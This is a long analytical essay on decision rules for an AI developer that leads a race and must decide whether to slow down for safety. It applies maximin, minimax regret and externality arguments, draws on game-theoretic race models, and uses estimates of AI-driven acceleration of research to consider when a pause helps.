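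Maximin and minimax regret differ here because the leader cannot avoid some loss. With a short lead, even the better option loses 20. Under maximin, the whole loss of 30 counts against slowing, while under minimax regret only the 10 that a better choice would have saved counts. Manski, an economist who has long argued for minimax regret, considers this its chief attraction in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025). A policy with a small maximum regret is "uniformly near optimal", meaning it is never far from the best available choice, whatever the facts turn out to be. He uses the rule where he thinks no probability would be credible.

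In a choice between two options with two states of the world, minimax regret always leads to the same decision as expected value with even odds. Under both rules, the leader slows if *A* is larger than *B* and races if *A* is smaller. A leader that claims to know nothing about its rivals and follows minimax regret therefore acts as if the chance of a short lead were 50%. If its evidence suggests the chance is 10%, following the rule means ignoring that evidence.

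The rule also gives some support to a middle course. Manski considers a planner who must assign many similar patients to one of two treatments without knowing which is better. Giving some patients each treatment ensures that not everyone gets the worse one. The share that minimises the maximum regret has the same form as the break-even formula. For the leader, the share of slowing is 15/(15 + 25), or 0.375.

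At that share, the regret is 62.5% of 15 if the lead is long and 37.5% of 25 if it is short. Both are about 9.4, well below the 15 from pure racing. A leader following maximin would reject the mixture because its worst case is a loss of 29.4 instead of 20. With these losses, a leader following expected value would also race fully or not at all, except at exactly the break-even probability.

It is less clear what slowing by 37.5% would mean in practice. A leader could toss a weighted coin, but after the toss it would either race or slow, and it could still lose 15 or 25 more than it had to. It could also delay for a month and a half instead of four months. The calculation assumes that a smaller delay does proportionately less damage, but a leader with a one-month lead would lose first place with either delay.

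The closest match to Manski's patients would be a series of repeated choices in which a leader slows before three of every eight new models. Manski recommends that a planner in a repeated choice revise the share as evidence comes in, and a leader could also learn from how its rivals reacted to each pause. But Manski's planner has a new group of patients each time, regardless of how earlier patients fared, while a leader that is overtaken after its first pause may no longer be the leader when the next choice comes.

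### Options that nobody chooses

The best-known objection to minimax regret is that adding an option that nobody would choose can change the choice between the others. In the version of the example where being overtaken means a loss of 5, slowing is the better choice by regret. Suppose the leader can also share its technology with the rival in return for a joint slowdown. The leader then loses 30 if its lead is long, because it gives away a great deal, but only 12 if its lead is short, because it gives away little and gains a safer race.

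| Option | Loss with a long lead | Loss with a short lead | Largest regret without the offer to share | Largest regret with the offer to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 20 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Slow | 5 | 30 | 10 | 18 |
| Share technology and slow together | 30 | 12 | – | 25 |

Sharing has the largest regret of the three, so the leader rejects it. But sharing is the best choice if the lead is short, so adding it raises the regret of slowing in that case from 10 to 18. The leader therefore switches from slowing to racing, although neither option has changed and it has rejected the new one. Under expected value or maximin, adding the offer would not change how racing and slowing rank against each other.

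Defenders of the regret rule reply that regret should depend on what the leader could have done. Once sharing is possible, a leader that slows alone with a short lead misses a better outcome. This is a fair account of regret, but it makes the rule awkward to use, because the leader's decision can then depend on whether its lawyers think a particular deal is possible. A leader that follows the rule should at least list its realistic options before calculating anything, and check whether its decision changes when it leaves one out.

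### When the leader can give only a range

Most leaders know something about the odds but cannot state them exactly. They might put the chance of a short lead between 20% and 60%. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability, and Sunstein calls it bounded uncertainty. A narrower range is closer to an ordinary probability.

Slowing has an expected loss of 13 at the bottom of that range and 29 at the top, against 20 for racing. The break-even probability of 37.5% lies inside the range, so expected value gives no single answer. Decision theorists have proposed several ways to go on:

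- Under gamma-maximin, the leader compares the highest expected losses in the range, 29 for slowing and 20 for racing, and races.
- Under a rule called E-admissibility, either choice is permissible, because each has the lower expected loss for some probability in the range.
- Under a version of minimax regret, the leader compares how far each option can fall short of the better expected loss. This is at most 7 for racing and 9 for slowing, so it races, but only just.
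- Under a rule due to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, the leader weights the highest and lowest expected losses according to its pessimism. It slows if it gives the highest less than about 44% of the weight.

These rules disagree more sharply over other ranges. If the leader put the chance between 10% and 50%, slowing would have an expected loss of between 9 and 25. A leader following gamma-maximin would still race, because the worst expected loss from slowing, 25, is more than the 20 from racing. One following minimax regret would slow, because the expected loss from racing could be as much as 11 higher than from slowing, while the loss from slowing could be at most 5 higher than from racing.

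The limits of a range matter only if they fall on different sides of the break-even probability, so the critics' objection that a range only moves the guesswork does not always apply. A leader that cannot defend 37% as the chance of a short lead may find it no easier to defend 60% as the upper limit. But if it is sure that the chance is between 5% and 30%, it should slow, and all four rules agree. In Sunstein's similar example from regulation, a government can adopt a rule that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion without knowing how likely any of those benefits are.

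Each of the rules for ranges also has a weakness. Gamma-maximin is milder than maximin, but it still judges each option only by the pessimistic end of the range. E-admissibility leaves the leader free to choose on other grounds, such as profit. It also allows a leader that decides month by month to slow for three months and race in the fourth, each time with good reason. If the safety work is useless until it is finished, the leader will have lost three months of its lead for no benefit. The leader can avoid this by choosing a whole plan at the start and changing it only when new evidence arrives.

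Worst-case rules become more useful when the leader can say how short its lead might be, as well as how probable a short lead is. In the earlier example of delays of up to four months, a leader that stayed ahead had an expected loss of 20 with no delay, and this fell with each extra month to 5 after four months. A leader that was overtaken lost 45. If a lead of under a month is a realistic possibility, the leader races under both maximin and minimax regret. If it can rule that out, a one-month delay has a worst case of 14 and a maximum regret of 9, and both rules give that delay. If it can also rule out a lead of under two months, both rules give a two-month delay.

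Under both rules, the leader delays for exactly as long as the shortest lead it considers realistic. An American government that took Zhang Yaqin's estimate of two or three months as its shortest realistic lead over China could delay for two months. An American company that cannot rule out a rival two weeks behind it could delay for at most two weeks.

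## Who bears the cost of losing and who bears the cost of catastrophe

A leader can apply any of these decision rules correctly and still choose badly for everyone else, because it weighs only its own losses. If a rival overtakes it, the leader loses profits, influence or security, but the rival gains much of what it loses. Customers who leave one AI company mostly go to another. A catastrophe harms everyone, but the leader counts only its own share of the harm.

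Economists call this kind of cost an externality. It falls on people other than the actor who causes it, so the actor doesn't take it into account. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) write that new technologies in a contest between great powers often involve "private benefits and broadly distributed risks".

### The planner's break-even probability

A neutral planner would count gains and losses equally, whoever they fall on. In the worked example, the leader loses 20 if it is overtaken. If 18 of those units pass to the rival and the other 2 are a real loss, such as the disruption of changing suppliers, the planner counts a change of leader as a loss of 2. Slowing with a short lead then has an expected loss of 27 for the planner, including 25 from the danger the rival poses, compared with 45 for the leader.

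The table applies the break-even formula to the planner, the leader, and a leader that fears second place more. Racing has an expected loss of 20 for all three.

| Who decides | Cost of being overtaken | Expected loss from slowing at an even chance of a short lead | Slow if the chance of a short lead is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral planner | 2 | 16 | 68% |
| Leader | 20 | 25 | 37.5% |
| Leader that fears second place more | 60 | 45 | 19% |

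If the chance of a short lead is 50%, the leader races, but the planner would have it slow down. Both would slow down if the chance were below 37.5%, and both would race if it were above 68%. The externality therefore matters most when the leader cannot tell whether its lead is long enough.

The planner's figure rises further if the loss of 100 from a catastrophe is only the leader's share. With the probabilities in the example, and with *T* for the cost of being overtaken and *C* for the cost of a catastrophe,

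break-even probability = 0.15 / (0.2 + *T*/*C*).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If ten parties would each lose 100 in a catastrophe, a planner who kept *T* at 20 but counted all ten losses would also get 68%. A planner who made both corrections would get 74%.

The figure can never exceed 75% in this example, however little the planner cares about who is first. Some precautionary racing is in everyone's interest, because a rival in front has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a racing leader has a 20% chance. Even the planner would therefore want the leader to race if its lead were almost certainly short.

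Racing also benefits outsiders by bringing useful AI to the public sooner, which the leader leaves out. If a four-month delay with a long lead harmed the public by 3 units, by postponing medicines and cheaper services, the planner's break-even probability would fall from 68% to 63%. A planner who expected much larger benefits, or thought the risk of catastrophe much smaller, could have a break-even probability closer to the leader's.

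### Two sources of excess speed

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), is the earliest of three formal papers on this problem. It models two states competing to be the first to use a technology that gives a lasting advantage. Every round, each state either waits or deploys a version of the technology. Each state also has a level of knowledge from one to three, which may rise by chance at the end of a round. A more powerful version is more likely to win, but below level three it is also more likely to cause a disaster. At level three, a state can deploy safely.

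A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*. Stafford and colleagues call *e* the enmity between the states and assume that it is less than 1, so losing is always better than a disaster. The worked example corresponds to an enmity of 0.2. This assumption excludes anyone who thinks losing is at least as bad as a disaster.

The two states' payoffs add up to −*e* if either state wins and −2 if there is a disaster. A planner who counted both states equally would not care which of them won, yet each state would accept some risk of disaster to avoid losing. Stafford and colleagues find that greater enmity never lowers the lowest level of risk the two can sustain, and often raises it.

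They also find that a state may be most dangerous when it is somewhat behind. If enmity is high and the weaker state's technology has a fair chance of working, it deploys early because it expects to lose otherwise. Once it has caught up, it can deploy an equally powerful version more safely. A leader that slows down and lets such a rival catch up may therefore make the rival less reckless. The weaker state waits if enmity is low or if it is too far behind to win, and a clear lead is then safer.

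In this model, both states see each other's level of knowledge at the start of every round, so the leader always knows that it is ahead, even though it may not know who will win.

Stafford and colleagues then change the model so that a disaster harms mainly the state that causes it. The states still take too much risk, because the winner still harms the loser. Racing can therefore be excessive even without a shared catastrophe. This leaves open how much of the excess comes from the contest for first place and how much from the shared danger. Gan (2026) tries to separate the two in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

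Gan models three equal companies during takeoff. Each chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, one wins a commercial prize, and a company that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning.

Gan asks how much another month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard, roughly the sum of the monthly risks, before a company will accept the delay. Delay has an ordinary cost of 0.25% a month because profits come later. If one of three companies delays alone, it also loses some of its chance at the prize, which costs it another 2.5% a month, for a total of 2.75%. But it counts only a third of the hazard that its own research creates, so the actual reduction must be three times as large, or about 8.3%. If all three companies follow a common rule, a reduction of 0.25% is enough,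 because one of them will win the prize anyway and the rule is based on the whole hazard.

| Case in Gan's model | Reduction in hazard needed to justify another month | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Arriving early no longer helps win the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Each company counts all the hazard it creates | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
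| A common rule binds all three | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The racing companies get through takeoff in 18 months, and the common rule stretches it to 69. The contest for the prize seems to cause most of the difference, since removing it closes 91% of the gap in risk if it is removed first and 39% if the companies already count the whole hazard, an average of 65%. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and the hazard the companies don't count becomes the larger cause.

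These percentages are illustrative. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability, which makes a strong contest almost bound to follow. How the two causes combine is more convincing, because it does not depend on those settings. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger behaves as if every benefit of speed, including beating its rivals, were three times as large.

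The common rule is also extreme, because spending 0.06% of computing power on capability for nearly six years is close to a halt. If the rule could delay the end of takeoff by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 47%. But Gan counts only the companies' own losses. Including everyone else's losses would strengthen the case for a slower pace, although including customers' gains from faster progress would weaken it.

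In Gan's model, no company starts with a lead or reacts to one during the race. Arriving first helps but doesn't guarantee the prize. A company that arrives a year before two equal rivals wins it 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three arrive together. A leader would have more reason to race if it expected a small advantage to make winning almost certain.

If one company follows the common rule alone, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they devote to capability only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one expected if all three companies followed the rule. This supports rules that bind every company, but it is also evidence that restraint by one company does some good.

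### Why safer technology may not make the race safer

Companies that ignore part of the danger may respond to an improvement in safety by going faster. Gan applies this point to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and oversight by independent board committees, but the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, if the accord led every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the companies would also raise the share used for capability from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

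Stafford and colleagues find that small safety improvements can make a race more dangerous. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3 and a risk of disaster above about 20% per attempt, neither the leader nor its rival deploys its most powerful version while one of them is ahead. If safety research cuts that risk to just below 17%, both deploy their most powerful versions at every stage, and the overall danger rises. Larger improvements eventually make the race safer.

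Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the threat of a catastrophe, however severe, would not make competitors stop. In his model, two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can. The first to deploy takes the prize, and if its system is unsafe, both suffer the same loss. A player that waits is exposed to its rival's system instead of its own. If the two systems are equally dangerous, a player expects the same loss from catastrophe whether it leads or follows, so that loss does not affect its choice between deploying first and waiting.

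Suppose a system costs 4 units to build and has a 20% chance of causing a loss of 100 to each player. If its rival won't deploy, a player gains from deploying only if the prize is above 30. But a player that expects its rival to deploy anyway will go first for any prize above 5. If the loss from a catastrophe doubles to 200, the first threshold rises to 55 and the second stays at 5. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

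This result depends on the follower being ready to deploy as soon as the leader hesitates. It applies to the short-lead column of the worked example, where the leader races even if first place is worth very little. With a long lead, slowing prevents part of the danger, so the size of the catastrophe matters again, and a leader that is unsure of its lead should take that size into account. If the loss from a catastrophe doubled in the worked example, the leader's break-even probability would rise from 37.5% to 50%.

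Tan suggests making developers legally liable for unsafe deployment and having the winner share the prize. Sharing would directly reduce the leader's loss from being overtaken. If a prior agreement returned half of that loss of 20, the leader's break-even probability would rise to 50%, closer to the planner's. Liability is harder to rely on, because no court could collect damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Tan replies that liability could still deter companies beforehand, since the same faults cause smaller disasters.

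### Whether a rival's victory harms everyone

Many supporters of racing would reject the planner's figure of 2 because they think a victory by an authoritarian state or a reckless company would be a loss for the whole world. If they are right, a leader that protects its position also protects other people, and its private calculation is closer to the public interest than the externality argument suggests.

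The planner can include this harm. Suppose a lasting worldwide dictatorship would be half as bad as a catastrophe, so it counts as a loss of 50. The loss from a change of leader then rises with how much more likely a rival's win makes such a dictatorship.

| Extra chance of a lasting dictatorship if the rival wins | Planner's cost of a change of leader | Slow if the chance of a short lead is below |
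|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 68% |
| 10 percentage points | 7 | 56% |
| 20 percentage points | 12 | 47% |
| 36 percentage points | 20 | 37.5% |

With 36 extra percentage points, the planner reaches the same figure as the leader. If there is an even chance that the lead is short, the planner prefers racing with anything above 16 points. Someone who thinks dictatorship is as bad as a catastrophe would need only 8. These numbers are not absurd for a contest between the United States and China, so it would be wrong to dismiss the harm of losing as merely private.

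But the planner has to compare the rival's victory with the leader's own, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that an American victory would protect democracy. It could make a coup at home easier, and a hurried, secret project would leave little time for public oversight. If the chance of a lasting dictatorship were 30% after a Chinese victory and 15% after an American one, the planner should count only the 15-point difference. The break-even probability would then be 51%, rather than the 41% the planner would get by ignoring the American risk.

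The worked example already includes the argument about reckless companies, because it gives a rival in front a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe. Adding the rival's recklessness to the cost of being overtaken would count the same harm twice, so a planner who thought the rival more dangerous should raise the 25% instead. With the cost of a change of leader still at 2, the rival's chance of causing a catastrophe would have to be 43%, more than twice the risk from the racing leader, before the planner agreed with the leader's original figure.

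Tan calls the extra reason to race against a less careful rival the "saviour premium". It equals the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two developers' chances of causing one. In the worked example, the loss is 100 units and the difference is 5 percentage points, so the premium is 5 units. The more a developer fears a catastrophe, the larger its premium, so the people most worried about AI may have the strongest reason to build it quickly.

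The difficulty is that the leader estimates the premium itself. According to Tan, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI all reason this way, each presenting his own company as a corrective to worse alternatives. At most one of them can be right that his company is the most careful. A planner who could not tell which one would give the claim little weight, and would notice that it leads all three companies to go faster.

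A change of leader also does less harm when the competitors have more in common. Stafford and colleagues think Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up with an American weapon, but that Russia might. A commenter on the forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues similarly that the loser would probably survive and see many of its values realised if the winner shared them. Among American companies under the same laws, the planner's cost is therefore likely to be close to 2 unless one company is clearly more dangerous. These companies are also the least sure of their leads, so private and public interest probably diverge more for them than for the United States in its contest with China.

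For a government, the two losses are harder to separate. Katzke and Futerman quote the political scientist Nathan Sears, who points out that a threat to humanity is also a threat to every state. Rendall and colleagues still expect that some officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Such officials may still care about extinction, but they would be giving almost no weight to deaths in other countries while giving full weight to their own country's defeat.

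### Whether each side would slow if it were sure of the other

Trust is enough to secure cooperation in the kind of coordination game that Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, but it doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma. In a RAND report, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show that either game can describe the AI race, depending on how much is at stake in coming first.

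Two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated pace, and one of them is certain to build AGI. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. Being first is worth *A*, being second is worth *B*, and both countries pay a cost *c* if either accelerates. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

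The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, and the right side is the added danger to itself. The two countries together gain nothing from the contest, because *A* and *B* have the same total whoever wins, so both would be better off at the normal pace.

In the worked example, the difference between first and second place is 20, and racing adds 15 units of danger. If a country that holds back alone still has a 20% chance of being first, accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first by 30 percentage points. That is worth 0.3 times 20, or 6, which is less than the 15 units of added danger. The race is then a coordination game, and each country should hold back if it sees at least a 40% chance that the other will. If the difference between first and second place were 40, the required chance would be 80%. If it were above 50, a country should accelerate even if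 it were certain that the other would hold back, and the race would be a prisoner's dilemma.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a more hopeful conclusion. The post argues that if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is a coordination game when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10%. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the chance only has to exceed 1%. These thresholds don't depend on how bad losing would be.

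The post and the model by Abraham and colleagues disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens after both countries hold back. In the post, nobody builds superintelligence and nobody loses. In the model, somebody still builds AGI, so a country that holds back may come second even if its rival does the same. This assumption fits a delay of a few months better, because development resumes afterwards. The post's assumption fits a lasting ban, as does the moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues.

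Hunter Ash, whom the post quotes, thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them and retaliate if attacked. But if building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, a country that held back and was deceived would have nothing to retaliate with. This is still a coordination game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, but each side needs more confidence that the other will hold back, which makes an agreement difficult in practice.

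Fudenberg and Koh find a similar division for companies that adjust their speed as the race goes on. In their model, described earlier, α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and *g* is the speed at which safety improves, as a fraction of full speed. They combine the danger along the racing path into a single number, the effective hazard. Two cutoffs then determine what the companies will do:

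- Below (1 − *g*) × (α − β), racing is stable and lasting restraint is not.
- Between that figure and (1 − *g*) × α, both racing and restraint are stable.
- Above (1 − *g*) × α, restraint is stable and unconditional racing is not.

The middle range exists because progress by one company takes profit from the other. If β were zero, the two cutoffs would be the same, and companies that were better off slowing together could easily do so.

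In one of their examples, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. By their formulas, two level companies that stay at the safety threshold each earn 0.40 per unit of current profit, while two that race forever each earn about 0.34. But a company with a small lead over a rival that always races would earn 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing until the rival caught up. So the leader races to avoid losing about 1.5%, although both companies could gain about 16% by slowing together.

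Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' own losses from a disaster. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about society's losses. In their model, the leader knows exactly how far ahead it is, except in the version with hidden capabilities. None of the three formal papers includes a leader that misjudges its lead, so they explain why a leader might race too readily even without making that mistake.

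A leader may also be able to offer its rival something in exchange for holding back. Stafford and Trager describe a pact in which the trailing state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing if each side gains more by keeping it than by breaking it, but whether it works depends on how far ahead the leader is. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that cooperation could become possible when a model of the race includes accumulating catastrophic risks. Both sides would have to take those risks seriously, and a leader offering a pact would still have to judge how much of its lead it was giving away.

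## How fast takeoff raises the price of a misjudged lead

The faster AI is improving, the more ground a leader gives up by waiting a month. In takeoff, when AI does much of the work of improving AI, developers may make as much progress in a month as they once made in most of a year. A lead of a few months then becomes a large gap in capability, and misjudging the lead by a month has far worse consequences than before.

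### One month too long

In an example with invented numbers, a rival is three months behind the leader on the same path. At a threshold on that path, AI becomes good enough at research to speed up progress tenfold. The table starts when the leader reaches the threshold. It gives capability in months of progress at the old pace, with the threshold as zero.

| Month | Leader that does not pause | Leader that pauses for four months | Rival |
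|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 50 | 10 | 20 |

A leader that pauses for four months just before the threshold lets its rival cross first by one month. When the leader resumes, it is ten months of ordinary progress behind, rather than the one month it would be without the speed-up.

The leader can pause for up to three months without falling behind, whenever it stops, because the rival goes through the same stages at the same speed three months later. If the leader stops at month 1, when its capability is 10, the rival reaches 10 at month 4. Takeoff changes only how much the leader loses by pausing too long, which rises from one month of ordinary progress to ten for each extra month.

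A leader can easily get this wrong, because a lead is usually measured as if the rival will keep its present pace. At month 1 the rival is 12 months of ordinary progress behind and has not yet sped up, so the leader appears to have a 12-month lead. If the leader paused for six months, the rival would catch up after three months and be 30 months of ordinary progress ahead by the end of the pause.

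Secrecy also hides more progress during takeoff. A rival that keeps a model internal for a month hides one month of ordinary progress before the threshold, but ten months' worth after it.

Suppose pausing another month would help the leader as much if its lead is long enough as it would hurt if the lead is too short. By the break-even formula, the extra month is worthwhile as long as the chance that the lead is too short is below 50%. If takeoff multiplies the harm by ten and leaves the benefit unchanged, that chance must be below one in 11, or about 9%. By this reasoning, a leader in takeoff should keep much more of its lead in reserve.

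### Why a rival may not follow the same path

The longest pause the leader can take without falling behind stays at three months only if the rival has to repeat the leader's work at the leader's speed. Theft is the most obvious exception. A rival that steals the leader's newest model at month 0 gains three months of ordinary progress, while one that steals it at month 3 gains 30 months. The stolen model can also do research, so the rival gets the speed-up too, though it can run only as many copies as its chips allow.

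A leader that can't protect its models could therefore lose its lead in the first week of a pause. Holden Karnofsky saw no plausible way to secure models against state-backed attackers within about two years without something close to a pause. If he is right, the leader should count on less than its measured lead. It also has a reason to improve security before takeoff, when a stolen model is worth less.

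Rivals can also learn from leaked or published research. Gan considers an ideal form of open source, in which every company immediately publishes its findings on capability. No company can then get ahead, and each bears all the danger its own research adds, so they slow to the pace that a common rule would set. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals also read what they publish. A leader whose findings leak slowly still gains by racing, but it keeps its lead for less time than it expects.

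Growth in computing power can also shorten a lead. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months whatever a company does, so a rival that reaches a given stage later has more of it by then. Gan gives no company a head start, but the model's equations can be used to calculate the effect of one. Suppose two companies have equal computing power, and one enters an 18-month takeoff three months after the other. The second company finishes only about 1.1 months after the first, but the gap in capability meanwhile grows almost sevenfold because progress is much faster near the end. A leader that saved its three-month lead for a late pause could then pause for little more than one month before losing the lead.

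A rival with fewer chips would instead fall further behind. If its research ran only five times faster past the threshold, it would reach the leader's month-3 capability at month 9, and the three-month lead would grow to six. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) attributes the American lead over China mainly to computing power and expects China to try hard to erase that advantage. While that advantage lasts, the American government's lead over China may therefore grow during takeoff, but an American company's lead over a competitor of similar size probably would not.

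Diminishing returns would make a large gap temporary. Suppose the speed-up falls from tenfold to twofold once a developer is 30 months of ordinary progress past the threshold, because the easy discoveries have run out. When the leader reaches that point, the rival is just crossing the threshold, 30 months behind. The rival makes up those 30 months of progress in three months, during which the leader makes six months of progress, so the gap shrinks to six months.

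### Slowing before takeoff or during it

The best reason to save a pause for takeoff is that safety research may speed up too. If safety research also ran ten times faster past the threshold, a three-month pause then would allow as much of it as 30 months at the old pace. Plan C, described earlier, relies on this argument. But people would have to trust the models doing the research while still trying to test those same models.

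Gan's model helps show how large the benefit would have to be. It includes two kinds of danger: running an AI system at a given capability adds danger every month, and training a stronger one adds danger with each increase in capability. A pause stops only the danger from training. A year of safety research cuts both kinds, at every later stage, to about 36% of what they would have been. In an 18-month takeoff, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

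In these equations, a three-month pause at the start of takeoff, with computing power held fixed, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 66%. The same pause halfway up the capability scale, about 15 months in, reduces it only to about 72%. The early pause helps more because the knowledge gained during it protects more of the later stages, and because the AI model that stays in use is less dangerous. The late pause would do as well only if safety research were about twice as productive during it. If research were ten times as productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 38%.

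The inputs are illustrative, so the comparison matters more than the percentages. A leader that expects AI to make safety research only slightly faster should pause early, while one that expects a large speed-up has a reason to wait.

The risk of misjudging the lead favours pausing early. A leader that pauses a month too long a year before the threshold has a year to make up the loss, but one that does so at the threshold falls ten months of ordinary progress behind almost at once. A reasonable compromise is to slow down shortly before takeoff, when models already resemble the dangerous ones but the leader can still recover from a mistake. To do this, the leader would need to know roughly where the threshold was.

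### The danger of racing rises too

Fast takeoff makes racing riskier, because a leader moving ten times faster has a tenth of the time to examine each new level of capability before the next one arrives. Supporters of racing can still argue that fast takeoff strengthens their case, because it also makes being overtaken much worse.

The table shows how both effects change the worked example. At the start, being overtaken counts as a loss of 20. The chance of catastrophe is 20% if the leader races, 5% if it slows with a long lead and 25% if a rival gets in front.

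| Effect of fast takeoff | Slow if the chance of a short lead is below |
|---|---|
| None | 37.5% |
| Being overtaken costs twice as much | 25% |
| All three chances of catastrophe double | 50% |
| Both of these changes | 37.5% |
| Being overtaken costs five times as much, and the chances of catastrophe double | 21% |

If both dangers grow by the same factor, the leader's choice doesn't change. A faster takeoff strengthens the case for racing only if it increases the harm from coming second by a larger factor than the danger of going fast. That may happen, since a 20% risk cannot grow tenfold, but the harm from coming second has a limit too. In the last row, being overtaken is already as bad as a catastrophe, and a leader that is 80% sure of a long lead should still slow down.

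### Estimates of the speed

*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, uses "intelligence explosion" to mean a rapid rise in capability that may begin once AI can design and build better AI. In the classic version, software improves without new chips. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a paper from Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, illustrates the possible scale with Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of what a million-fold gain might mean. A developer with 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast, might end up with 30 million superhuman ones thinking 120 times as fast as a human. The paper describes its own model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation whose exact numbers deserve little confidence.

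The most direct evidence of current speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

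The figure comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

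With models from all developers included, the estimate falls to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Outsiders can't tell from this whether Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

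A leader that pauses for a month too long loses two months of ordinary progress if AI is advancing at twice the old pace, and ten months if it is advancing at ten times the old pace. The loss will grow if the acceleration continues, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year.

A doubling is also more impressive than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must be working to produce it:

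- Capability depends on both better algorithms and more computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast.
- Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and experiments don't speed up, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
- Discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, so after several months at the faster pace the figure may be about ten.

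Cotra calls this figure very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar one, about 12. The same reasoning also suggests caution about the takeoff example. To make progress ten times as fast, AI would have to speed up researchers' labour at least a hundredfold, unless it also reduced the number of experiments needed.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says METR's findings persuaded him strongly that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderately that progress will then keep accelerating. Extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress, which rules out the view that a shortage of computing power stops it from helping much. But the shortage could still limit progress later. He thinks an explosion "could go either way", and that even without one, full automation would make progress two to three times faster.

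Some improvements in algorithms may also depend on scale, making training only slightly more efficient in a small experiment but several times more efficient in a very large run. If so, growing computing power contributed more to past progress than it seemed to, and software alone would achieve less. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson accepts the point but expects the effect to be small, based on his guess about how companies measure their progress.

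The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, drew a bolder conclusion in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group calculates that the acceleration METR attributes to AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They now think a superhuman AI researcher, one that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI, will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. In August, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only a 50% chance of such a system arriving before 2029.

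### Where progress looks slower

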